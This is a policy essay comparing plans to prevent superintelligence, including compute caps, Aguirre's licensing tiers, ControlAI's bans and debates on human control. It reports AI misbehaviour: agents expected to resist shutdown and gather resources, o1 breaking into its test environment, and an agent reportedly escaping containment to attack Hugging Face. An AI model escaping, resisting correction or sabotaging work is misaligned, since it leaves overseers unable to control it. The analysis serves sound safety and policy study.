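# Avoiding superintelligence instead of aligning it: plans that count success as not building it

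## Two ways a plan for superintelligence can succeed

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is substantially better than humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. Many AI companies say they want to build it, and researchers and campaign groups have published plans for how the world should respond. Most of these plans accept that somebody will build ASI and aim to make it do what people want. A smaller number of plans aim to prevent anyone from building it, either ever or until people know how to control it.

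The smaller group contains few plans. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) found only a few plans for a halt that were detailed enough to assess, and two of them are relevant here. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) asks governments to block the development of AI that is smarter than humans, general and autonomous. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes policies to prevent the development of ASI for 20 years. A third plan came later from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The fourth plan, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues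 (2025) propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, is a research programme to develop "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own.

A plan's success condition is the state of the world in which the plan has worked. For an avoidance plan, that means nobody builds superintelligence, or any uncontrollable general agent, either at all or before certain conditions hold.

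### Terms

An agent observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach goals. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how strongly a system pursues goals, how intelligent it is, and its affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. An AI that can only exchange text with one operator has few affordances, but it can still influence the operator. Internet access gives it many more.

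Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across cognitive tasks. Aguirre finds "human-level" too vague because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A superhuman chess program lacks generality, and a chatbot that needs a person to direct every step lacks autonomy. Aguirre uses the term "Tool AI" for AI that lacks at least one of the three properties and stays under human control.

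Definitions of ASI vary in how capable a system must be. Scher and colleagues require AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, from ControlAI, the campaign group behind *A Narrow Path*, sets a higher threshold, describing systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined". The earlier draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) requires only better-than-human performance in "most or all domains". A system that outdid people at most tasks but failed at a few would fall under Miotti's ban, but quite possibly not under one that used ControlAI's definition. The difference matters less than it might, because the plans set their limits well below ASI. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has AGI that can automate AI research, since such systems might produce ASI within months or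 a few years.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or humanity want, even when nobody can check it. According to Aguirre, the system must be competent, understand what "we" want, and actually do it. Competence is the part developers know how to improve. Understanding is harder, because people disagree with each other and are often unsure what they want. Getting the system to do what we want is hardest, because developers can reward acceptable behaviour but have no method that guarantees the system will care about the reasons behind the reward. Aguirre compares a system that doesn't care to a psychopath who knows the rules and keeps them when it suits him.

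Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or four million billion billion operations. Avoidance plans use compute as a stand-in for capability because inspectors can measure it. Nobody can tell in advance what a model will be able to do, but training a leading one takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The stand-in is imperfect because, as algorithms and data improve, developers get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed cap allows stronger systems each year.

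### Two worlds in 2045

Suppose that in 2045 ASI exists and alignment has worked, so the system does what people want even in matters too complicated for anyone to check. Suppose instead that in 2045 nobody has built ASI. Doctors, engineers and scientists use AI that is very strong in some areas, the law keeps it within limits, and nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence.

Plans that aim at an aligned superintelligence differ mostly in who should build it and how fast. Scher and colleagues list some of the options: governments could license developers or run one joint international project, or one country could race ahead while slowing its opponents. A plan with a long delay can also belong in this group. Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher), Thomas Larsen and four co-authors published one in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would spread the development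 of superintelligence over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". The delay is meant to give people time to solve problems on the way to superintelligence, so the plan would be unfinished if superintelligence still didn't exist in 2045.

Judged by their stated aims, the avoidance plans sort the two worlds differently, and they do not all agree with each other.

| Plan | No ASI in 2045 | Aligned ASI in 2045 |
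|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Larsen and co-authors | Unfinished | Success |
| Aguirre | Success | Failure, unless humanity as a whole chose it deliberately and was ready for it |
| *A Narrow Path* | Success of its first phase | Success only if it came after the 20 years and under human control |
| Scher and colleagues | Success so far | Success if the halt ended because the risks had been dealt with |
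| Bengio and colleagues | Success if non-agentic AI supplies the benefits | Success if its makers had a safe design before they built it |

The last column includes conditions because a good outcome can come from luck. Suppose a company broke the ban in 2030, built ASI without knowing how to align it, and found that it behaved well. People in 2045 might be delighted, but the prohibition would still have failed, because it existed to prevent that gamble. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable, and a good result does not change how likely extinction was when the company took the risk.

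Aguirre's objection would apply even if alignment were completely solved. A benevolent superintelligence would sometimes have to disobey people who asked it to do harm, and at that point people are no longer in control. The owners of an obedient one would be tempted to hand over decisions that they could never practically take back. And any government that saw a rival obtain an obedient superintelligence would have strong reasons to steal or destroy it. Readers who care only about how well people's lives go may not find this decisive, because a benevolent system that refuses harmful orders sounds like a fairly good outcome. The objection is stronger for those who think humanity's say over its own future matters in itself.

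A world without ASI is only a provisional success, because whatever kept ASI from being built up to 2045 has to work again in 2046. For this reason, *A Narrow Path* devotes a whole phase of its plan to international institutions. But a success condition need not be a final state. An essay from the research organisation Forethought uses the term "viatopia" for a state of the world from which humanity is well placed to reach an excellent future, even if it doesn't yet know what that future looks like. The essay offers viatopia as a guide for the transition to superintelligence, so it doesn't argue for avoidance. Still, most avoidance plans treat the world without ASI in much the same way, as a state that gives people time to work out what to do next.

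### What "avoidance" can mean

In the plainest sense, avoiding superintelligence means that nobody ever builds it. None of the four plans commits to this. Aguirre's comes closest, because its gates stay closed by default and no set date or test opens them. But he allows that humanity "may eventually choose" to build more powerful and more independent systems, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely. His chapter *Engineering the future* also adds "at least for a while!" to the choice not to replace people with machines.

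Avoidance can also mean that nobody builds superintelligence until stated conditions hold. Scher and colleagues would postpone ASI for as long as it takes to solve the critical problems of alignment, potentially decades. *A Narrow Path* proposes 20 years of prevention, then a stable system of international oversight, then the scientific foundations for transformative AI under human control. Plans of this kind need to state what somebody must show before the prohibition ends, because otherwise a temporary ban is hard to distinguish from a permanent one in practice.

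Bengio and colleagues propose building AI that is highly intelligent but not an agent. Their Scientist AI could be extremely capable, and they hope it would stay safe because it has no goals to pursue. Aguirre's Tool AI, by contrast, may act with a good deal of autonomy as long as it is narrow or not very intelligent. Unlike a prohibition, a safe design does not by itself stop another developer from building a dangerous system, so Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks the actions of other people's agents. Another proposed use is to help researchers build superintelligence more safely later on, so their plan does not rule out superintelligence either.

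### From relinquishment to a compute cap

The proposal to give up a dangerous technology before it exists is older than modern AI. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made it in a 2000 Wired article about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. His central worry was that a machine or organism that copies itself could spread from a single accident, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He first considered escape into space, but thought it would leave most people behind and that the same troubles might follow the rest. He also considered defensive shields, but thought they would be about as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He instead proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of these technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

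Joy had a discouraging precedent in mind. After the Second World War, an American report proposed that states hand nuclear weapons work over to an international agency. A version of the proposal, the Baruch Plan, went to the United Nations in June 1946, but the members never adopted it. Joy also saw that his own case was harder, because anyone can copy an idea, while uranium has to be mined and refined. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better answer.

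The idea reached a wide audience in AI on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* records that Bengio, later the lead author of the Scientist AI paper, signed it. The letter allowed for powerful AI once people could be confident in its effects, so it is closer to a plan for safe development than to a refusal to build. Its weak point was the six months, which had no obvious connection to how long the safety work would take.

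Two proposals of November 2023 went further. The first version of Aguirre's essay, *Close the Gates*, argued for holding AI at roughly the scale of that year, around 10^24 FLOP for training and 10^15 operations a second for running a model. Aguirre conceded that nobody knew where the dangerous threshold lay, but he wanted to stop there because the race would be harder to interrupt later and people can rarely recall a system once it has spread. He thought the limit would sacrifice little, since AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had needed about a hundred-thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4. He wrote that superhuman AI could wait because "we can always choose to pursue it later and under better control."

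The other proposal was Miotti's draft treaty, which borrowed from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would prohibit any AI system above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24. They would also ban AGI and ASI regardless of compute, which would cover dangerous systems below the cap. The parties would review the cap at least once a year and expect to lower it as algorithms improved. The open letter gave the length of its pause in months, whereas the treaty would let an international agency lift the moratorium if it obtained "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

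Focusing on compute also partly addressed Joy's difficulty about ideas. Algorithms spread as freely as he feared, but advanced chips are physical objects made in a few factories, and inspectors can count them. Two years later, Scher and colleagues set the threshold for their own training ban at the same figure, 10^24 FLOP.

### AI in late 2026

All four plans were responses to weaker systems than those now in use. In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that most released models could not carry out complex plans that demanded high accuracy. As of December 2026, the strongest public models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still fall short of ASI, which would have to outperform people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but the mix of autonomy, generality and intelligence that Aguirre warned about is now partly present in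 ordinary products. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues believed their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it then, but warned that further advances could make it less effective.

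## Keep the Future Human: prohibiting AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable at once

Aguirre would use worldwide caps on computation to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and liability law and licensing to keep companies from developing AGI. AGI is harder to restrict because people disagree about when a system counts as AGI, and a compute cap would have to be very low to rule it out. He therefore sorts AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence, and reserves the strictest rules for those that are high in all three.

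### Why the combination matters

Aguirre argues that generality makes an AI system less predictable. A chess program may play moves that nobody foresaw, but it will go on playing chess, whereas a general system can surprise its makers in what it does as well as in how well it does it. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text accurately, and it gained abilities that its developers had neither planned nor predicted. If such a system only answers questions, a person can still decide whether to act on a surprising answer, but an autonomous system can act without that check. High intelligence then makes the system effective at pursuing its goals, whatever they are. Aguirre expects any highly competent agent to gather resources, resist shutdown and extend its own abilities, because doing so helps with almost any goal.

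A system that lacks autonomy, generality or high capability is easier to keep in check. A trading bot acts alone and DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the best human Go players, but each is limited to one task. Human experts can catch the mistakes of a general chatbot that is less capable than they are. In early 2025 only humans combined all three properties, which is why Aguirre thinks a machine with all three could replace workers instead of helping them.

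Most of what the prohibition would still allow is tool AI. Aguirre would keep "oracles" that answer questions without acting, narrow systems at any level of skill, and general systems at about human level. Developers could also combine several limited models with ordinary software into a larger system whose workings people can follow. Only the whole system would be both general and highly capable. For tools that act on their own, he wants a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The best reason would be a mathematical proof that the program has some property, such as that a human can shut it down. In 2025 researchers could prove this kind of thing only for short programs and simple properties, and he hoped that AI would extend the method.

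He compares tool AI to a chainsaw, which can hurt people, and AGI to a pet tiger, which is dangerous by nature. Tool AI would still bring scams, manipulation and job losses, and he calls it only "(probably, in principle) manageable". The computer scientist Stuart Russell endorses the essay on its campaign page, *We must not build AI to replace humans*, because he thinks people can have the enormous benefits they expect from AGI without building it.

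### The rules

Companies would have to report any training that uses more than 10^25 FLOP and any system that runs at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. About 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips together reach that speed, and they would take nearly four months to perform 10^25 operations. At first, companies would submit good-faith estimates each quarter. Later, they would attach to each model output a cryptographic proof of the compute used.

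The caps are a hundred times higher, at 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP per second. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the first cap would allow about fifty times as much. That cap is also a thousand times higher than the training limit he suggested in 2023, and his limit on running speed is 100,000 times higher. He estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10^15 FLOP per second to keep up with human thought. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 needed far more because it worked through many attempts before answering. He estimates that it needed around 10^20 FLOP per second, equal to his cap, to match human speed on a set of abstract puzzles.

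A company might try to evade the training cap by training a huge model, using its output to teach a small one, and reporting only the small one's training. Aguirre therefore counts every computation that could have changed the final output, including data preparation, fine-tuning and the training of any larger model used as a teacher. The count stops only where a human has significantly changed the input.

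Enforcement would rely on security features in AI chips, which can tie a chip to approved uses, much as an owner can lock a stolen phone. A regulator could license a fixed amount of computing, after which the chips would stop until the regulator granted more. In Aguirre's example, the United States would first ask companies to pause any training run above the cap, and could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. An agreement with China and other countries would come next, with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new agency could lower the caps as algorithms improved, or raise them if it judged that safe.

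Aguirre would begin with liability because regulation takes time. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. Anyone who built or ran an AI system that was highly autonomous, general and capable would be strictly liable for the harm it caused, so victims would not have to prove negligence. The law already applies strict liability to keeping wild animals and transporting explosives. Liability would also be joint and several, so every company responsible for the product could have to pay for the damage. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

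A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability through one of several safe harbours. It would have to show that its system was weak, narrow, passive, or guaranteed to be safe and controllable, and an agency or accredited auditor would have to approve the case. A system at or below a tenth of the compute caps would qualify on credible estimates alone. Aguirre hopes that companies would choose not to build full AGI once their own leaders bore the risk. But no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets, and he accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm. Licensing, in five risk tiers, would have to do that instead.

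| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; authorities may require a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, plus independent audits |
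| RT-3 | Strong in all three | National authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees the limit on risk, plus cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch nobody can remove, alignment with human values, and resistance to misuse |
| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP of training or 10^20 FLOP per second of operation | Prohibited unless countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

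### Four systems in the tiers

A system counts as strongly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strongly general if it has a wide scope, including tasks it wasn't trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

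Aguirre rates AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as strong in intelligence but not in generality. It also does not act on its own, so it belongs in RT-1. GPT-4 is general, but he rates it as neither autonomous nor expert, so it belongs in RT-1 too. That tier would have required nothing of OpenAI before training, although the separate reporting rule would have applied at 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The self-driving car is harder to classify because its tier depends on how well it drives. It is autonomous and narrow, so it falls in RT-1 if it drives worse than a human expert. If it drives as well as one, it also meets the test for intelligence and falls in RT-2, where its maker would have to register it and submit to independent audits. In either case, the maker could claim a safe harbour from strict liability because the system is narrow.

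A coding agent of late 2026 appears to be strong in all three properties, since it can often do a day's skilled work by itself. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes programmers as "beginning to cede authority" to agents that can pursue complex goals independently, and notes that other agents carry out market research, build product prototypes and make travel arrangements. Even if a developer's product only writes code, the model underneath is usually general, and Aguirre's safe harbour for narrow AI covers only systems designed and trained for a fixed and limited set of tasks. Having a person approve each step would do little to change the agent's classification, because the test counts a system as autonomous if someone can easily make it so. The agent therefore seems to fall in RT-3, or in RT-4 if its training or operation went over a cap.

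Its developer would then need to show "alignment with human values" to get a licence, so a plan meant to avoid AGI still makes alignment a legal requirement. Yet Aguirre himself says nobody knows how to make an AI genuinely care about what people want. If regulators held developers to that standard, they could license nothing in RT-3, and some products already on sale would have to be withdrawn. If they accepted good behaviour in tests, many companies could probably get a licence, and the tier would work much like ordinary safety regulation. Aguirre doesn't say how much evidence of alignment would be enough, so it is unclear whether his plan would ban today's agents or only supervise them.

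RT-3 also requires controllability, which can conflict with alignment when an owner gives a harmful order. Aguirre describes an intermediate kind of system that largely obeys but will not hurt others or break the law. A regulator could perhaps license such a system.

The coding agent also illustrates a problem that Aguirre concedes in a footnote. Pushing any one of the three properties very hard tends to raise the others, and it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He rated o3 as expert, and it was also general, so in early 2025 it would have sat in RT-2 as long as it only answered questions. Software that let it plan and act could have moved it into RT-3 without a new training run for inspectors to notice. Aguirre put a 90% likelihood on human-level agency arriving this way, by combining existing systems with known techniques.

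Of the tools that *Keep the Future Human* would preserve, expert systems that answer questions on any subject are among the most useful, but they are also the easiest to turn into agents. It suggests that developers could instead train "myopic" models that are deliberately bad at planning, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either might work while the developer keeps the model to itself, but the essay also warns that anyone with full access to a model can usually remove its safeguards by training it further.

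### Why an obedient AGI would still be unacceptable

Aguirre thinks the world would be at greater risk of war if somebody solved the technical problem and built an AGI that obeyed its owner perfectly. He supports this by listing four ways a race to AGI can end. The racers may stop, by agreement or under outside force. One may win and prevent the rest from catching up. They may destroy one another's ability to continue. Or several may reach superintelligence at about the same time.

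The winner of a race to AGI must also stop everyone else, or they will soon have AGI too. Rival governments would anticipate this and find an American AGI controlled by Washington as alarming as one that nobody controlled. They might start by sabotaging training runs or attacking chip factories. If several countries built AGI at about the same time, they would either lose control of their systems or face each other with extremely powerful weapons. Aguirre concludes that stopping is the only way to avoid both catastrophic war and a world run by AI.

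In the nuclear precedent, only the United States had nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb instead of attacking. A government that expected its rival's lead to be permanent would have more reason to strike, but it would also have to notice the breakthrough in time and believe that an attack would work. The argument makes a good case that an obedient AGI would raise the risk of war, but it doesn't establish that war would be close to certain.

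Rivals might also settle into a standoff. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal in which states detect each other's attempts at superintelligence and deter them by threatening sabotage. He doubts that preparing cyberattacks on data centres is clearly a good idea. If the standoff held, it would avoid war by keeping everyone from building superintelligence. That would support Aguirre's goal but weaken his forecast.

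Aguirre also says that no existing institution could hold AGI without inviting attack, but he accepts that countries might create one that could. *A Narrow Path* would send all frontier development through a single international body. Aguirre endorses that plan as well as his own, but warns that it needs more political will. His argument about war therefore applies to AGI built by rival companies and states, and is much weaker against a joint project that the major powers trusted.

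Obedience also makes AGI more useful to whoever owns it. An AGI can take over a worker's whole job, and wages are a large share of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year. A few companies could therefore collect income that now goes to most of the population. Safeguards that make a model refuse to help with a bomb don't prevent this, because replacing staff is a permitted use. Aguirre cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators, in which productivity and wages both rise as machines take over more parts of each job. Past a certain point in the model, productivity keeps growing but wages collapse because firms no longer need workers.

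Governments could respond by taxing the owners or holding shares for the public, and Aguirre recommends such measures for the smaller disruption that Tool AI would cause. Someone who accepts AGI could recommend the same measures on a larger scale. Aguirre's case then depends on whether people would still have the political power to win a share of the income once employers no longer needed their work. That worry is reasonable, but it is no reason to think redistribution is impossible.

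AI that obeys many owners brings a different danger. Today a person who wants a chemical weapon has to find chemists willing to help, and a capable, loyal AI would remove that obstacle. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any system goes rogue. He adds that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. A system that refused to help make dangerous technologies would reduce the danger, but it would no longer simply obey its owner.

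### Losing control of a system that means well

Aguirre expects competition to hand decisions to AI even if nothing goes wrong. A chief executive whose rivals use AGI advisers will use one too. Its advice will be consistently good, and eventually the executive will just click "yes, go ahead". He developed this argument later in 2025 in *Control Inversion*, an essay about whether people could control a superintelligence at all. It defines meaningful human control as people's ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency.

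*Control Inversion* gives three reasons why people would not keep these abilities. Control sets people against something faster and more strategic than they are. The gap in speed and complexity would make control impossible or meaningless even if alignment were perfect. And companies in a race have little time for careful safeguards. The gap in speed is the reason that applies to an obedient AGI, and Aguirre illustrates it with a human chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the staff live through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. They mean well, but they cannot wait that long for a signature, so they find ways to decide without one.

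Jack Clark of Anthropic, which builds such systems, found the analogy "quite persuasive". In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) thought the arguments were getting harder to rebut because problems that Aguirre and others had warned about for years were appearing in deployed systems.

Aguirre also appeals to the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In its simplest form, the law concerns a regulator with R possible responses to D possible disturbances. If different disturbances lead to different results whenever the regulator gives the same response, the regulator cannot reduce the results to fewer than D/R kinds. With twelve disturbances and three responses, there will be at least four kinds of result, and getting the same result every time would take twelve responses. Aguirre restates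 the law, roughly, as requiring a controller to have as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has degrees of freedom. He therefore compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws told it to do what the fern wanted, the two differ so much in speed and range of action that "control" would have no meaning. He says that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", but admits in a note that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics.

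The restatement is stricter than the law, which requires only that a regulator have enough responses to deal with whatever would spoil the intended result. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A shepherd with a dog controls a flock without controlling each sheep, and a delivery firm gets its parcels delivered on time without deciding how its drivers steer or carry boxes. By this definition, people could control a superintelligence without understanding every step it took, as long as they could tell whether they were getting what they wanted and could change their minds.

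Ashby himself describes how a small controller can govern a large system in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He imagines twenty men who have to keep 2,000 rooms at a steady temperature and humidity. They cannot work all the controls by hand, but as mechanics they can maintain machines that do. Similarly, correcting the temperature of a water bath 100 times a day for a year takes 36,500 choices between warmer and cooler. If 1,000 such choices are enough to specify a thermostat that makes the corrections instead, the designer's effort goes about 36 times further. Ashby even wonders whether people could build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society.

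Aguirre responds to the idea of regulation in stages by imagining that the fern charms a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but the company will do what the fern wants only as far as its managers happen to care about ferns. Unlike an air conditioner, a superintelligent agent might have aims of its own. Chin and colleagues accept the underlying point, since they say control requires the goals of the parts to agree well enough with the goals of the whole. The dispute is then about alignment again, because Ashby's law does not rule out control if every stage is aligned, and adding more stages won't help if any stage is not. The law therefore gives little support to the claim that control would fail even with perfect alignment.

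The story of the slow executive does not depend on Ashby's law, and it is harder to answer. Chin and colleagues also require whoever is in control to keep setting and revising the goals. An executive who wakes up, changes the company's direction and sees the staff follow is still in control, however little of the work the executive understands. But if the executive only ever approves what the staff suggest, the staff are setting the goals. An aligned superintelligence could leave people in either position, depending partly on whether they kept making up their own minds.

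Some researchers aim for a narrower kind of control called corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi (2026) presents this as a way to avoid specifying all of human values. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formally define a version called shutdown instructability and prove that a system with this property shuts down when it should, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming its user. The proof does not show how to train a superintelligence to have this property. *Control Inversion* does allow that a technical path to a controlled superintelligence may exist, through formally verified systems whose abilities grow gradually, but only if developers reverse nearly all their present priorities.

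Aguirre thinks a working off-switch would not be enough, because people may come to depend on a system so heavily that turning it off would do too much harm. He compares this to the difficulty of switching off the internet or the oil industry. But people can become that dependent on AI without AGI. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and Aguirre observes that students and companies already adopt AI because their competitors do. His rules would slow that process by keeping the most capable agents off the market, but competition would still push people to rely on the tools he permits.

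## A Narrow Path: twenty years without superintelligence

Aguirre would have regulators rate every system for autonomy, generality and intelligence. *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan of October 2024, instead sets four safety conditions, each of which blocks a different way of reaching superintelligence.

A Narrow Path has three phases. Phase 0 consists of national laws and regulators, and it succeeds if nobody builds superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 adds international institutions to keep rivalry between states or a rogue developer from undoing Phase 0. Phase 2 develops the science needed to build transformative AI and keep control of it. Even then, the aim is "not super intelligence, but transformative AI", as ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. In 2026 Miotti wrote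 that ControlAI was unsure whether the work should ever lead to a safe superintelligence, and that a worldwide ban would have to come first in any case.

The plan specifies 20 years partly because vague policies are hard to check. With a number, Miotti argues, people can go through the measures and ask whether they expect them to hold for that long. The period also gives slow governments time to set up regulators, negotiate a treaty and build a new science. ControlAI guessed in 2024 that superintelligence might be three to 15 years away. Miotti expects AI to automate most labour during the 20 years even without superintelligence. Aguirre counts that among the main harms of AGI, so a world that met ControlAI's condition for success could still fail Aguirre's.

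### AI that improves AI

Under the first condition, no AI may improve another AI. If developers let each generation of models design the next, progress could become too fast for human supervisors to keep up. Better models might also get around every other limit. For example, a cap on training compute does little if an AI keeps finding ways to get more out of the same chips.

Taken literally, the condition would ban much ordinary software, because programmers have long used programs to tune other programs. ControlAI therefore limits it to what it calls "found systems". Engineers write most software line by line, but to make a model such as ChatGPT, they set up a mathematical optimisation that adjusts billions of numbers until the output scores well. The model is whatever this process finds. Because nobody designs its inner workings, its limits can't be determined by inspecting them. Found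 systems may not improve found systems, but people may still improve AI, and handwritten code may still optimise handwritten code.

Under A Narrow Path, developers could not use GPT-4 for considerable help in building GPT-5, but they could use an AI to transcribe a meeting about GPT-5. In a 2024 interview, Miotti also exempted Nvidia's use of AI to design chips. An OpenAI engineer who writes code with a model's help falls in between, and Miotti would leave such edge cases to the courts. To settle them, inspectors would have to examine how the company worked, because testing the finished model would not show whether a person or an AI had written its training code.

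In *Critique of The Narrow Path*, the blogger starship006 (2024) doubted that anyone could define the "major role" in improving AI that the plan forbids AI to play. The plan lets a coding assistant correct typos or write trivial functions. But programmers often ask an assistant to draft functions they could have written more slowly themselves, and it is unclear how much time it must save before its role becomes major. A strict reading would stop laboratories from doing research as they now do, and they would strongly resist it, while a loose reading would restrict very little. The blogger would leave the condition out.

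When the same complaint came up in the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, its authors replied that the definition of found systems leaves most innocuous software alone. A commenter answered that it covers nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. The commenter is right about the definition, but the rule would only stop people from using ChatGPT to improve other models, so most ChatGPT users would notice nothing. The authors' reply settles only which systems the rule applies to, while the complaint was about how much help is too much. That question matters more now that models do so much of the coding at AI companies.

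ControlAI has since proposed another test in its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a 2026 draft law for the UK. The bill would make it a crime to pursue AI research that AI systems carry out, to a substantial extent, with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it shapes the aims, designs or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage. Under this test, engineers could accept any amount of code from a model, provided someone had approved the design.

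This is clearer than "major role", but it may be too easy to satisfy. The draft's rules on dangerous skills such as hacking disregard human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". The clause on research has no such wording, so a company might comply by having a manager approve every stage without understanding it. Aguirre's executive who just clicks "yes, go ahead" would probably comply. The draft is stricter on chips than Miotti was in 2024, because it also covers AI that has material autonomy in designing specialised AI hardware.

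*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) questions whether runaway self-improvement is likely, arguing that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear a more capable successor, much as people do. But this argument concerns what an AI would choose, and a company can order a model to work on its successor. The condition would still be needed unless the model refused or sabotaged the work.

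### Escape

The second condition bans any AI that can break out of its environment, meaning the machines and networks its operators intend it to run on. Such an AI might obtain computing power that nobody approved, and a licence or an off-switch would then do little to control it.

Miotti's example is a test of OpenAI's o1 model from September 2024. The testers gave it a hacking exercise that a set-up fault had made impossible. The model gained access to the virtual machine running the exercise, started a new environment and solved the problem there, without ever leaving the server. A more serious case followed in July 2026. According to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), OpenAI revealed that an agent under test had escaped a secure area and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face. The agent had reportedly been out for a week before OpenAI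 realised.

A regulator could test for this ability by confining a system and seeing whether it can get out. Miotti wants outside inspectors to judge the result and developers to carry the burden of proof. A developer that found the ability would have to remove or constrain it, or else withdraw the model.

The British version of ControlAI's policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* requires that AI systems not "be able to" escape, while the American version requires only that they not escape. Under the British wording, OpenAI's agent would have been unlawful as soon as it had the skill to escape. The American wording would have applied only once it got out, which OpenAI reportedly failed to notice for a week. The British rule is safer, but it could cover any model that is good at hacking, since breaking out of a network takes much the same skills as breaking in. Both versions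 would also let the regulator forbid operator-authorised access to outside networks if it was too broad to be safe. Many of today's agents depend on such access.

### Systems whose limits nobody can state

The third condition bans "unbounded" AIs, ControlAI's term for systems whose developers cannot say in advance what they will and will not be able to do. The ban guards against accidents in which a company trains a model for ordinary purposes and later finds that it can do something dangerous. Engineers calculate how many cars a bridge can carry before anyone drives over it, but AI developers may still be finding new abilities in a model a year after they test it.

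The regulator would ask for a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system will not use certain capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. This is fairly easy for narrow systems. A network trained only on cancer scans and unable to run code will not hack anything, and AlphaFold produces only protein structures. For a general model, Miotti suggests that a developer could show that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not inferred any from the rest. Better tools for inspecting a model's internals might also be enough.

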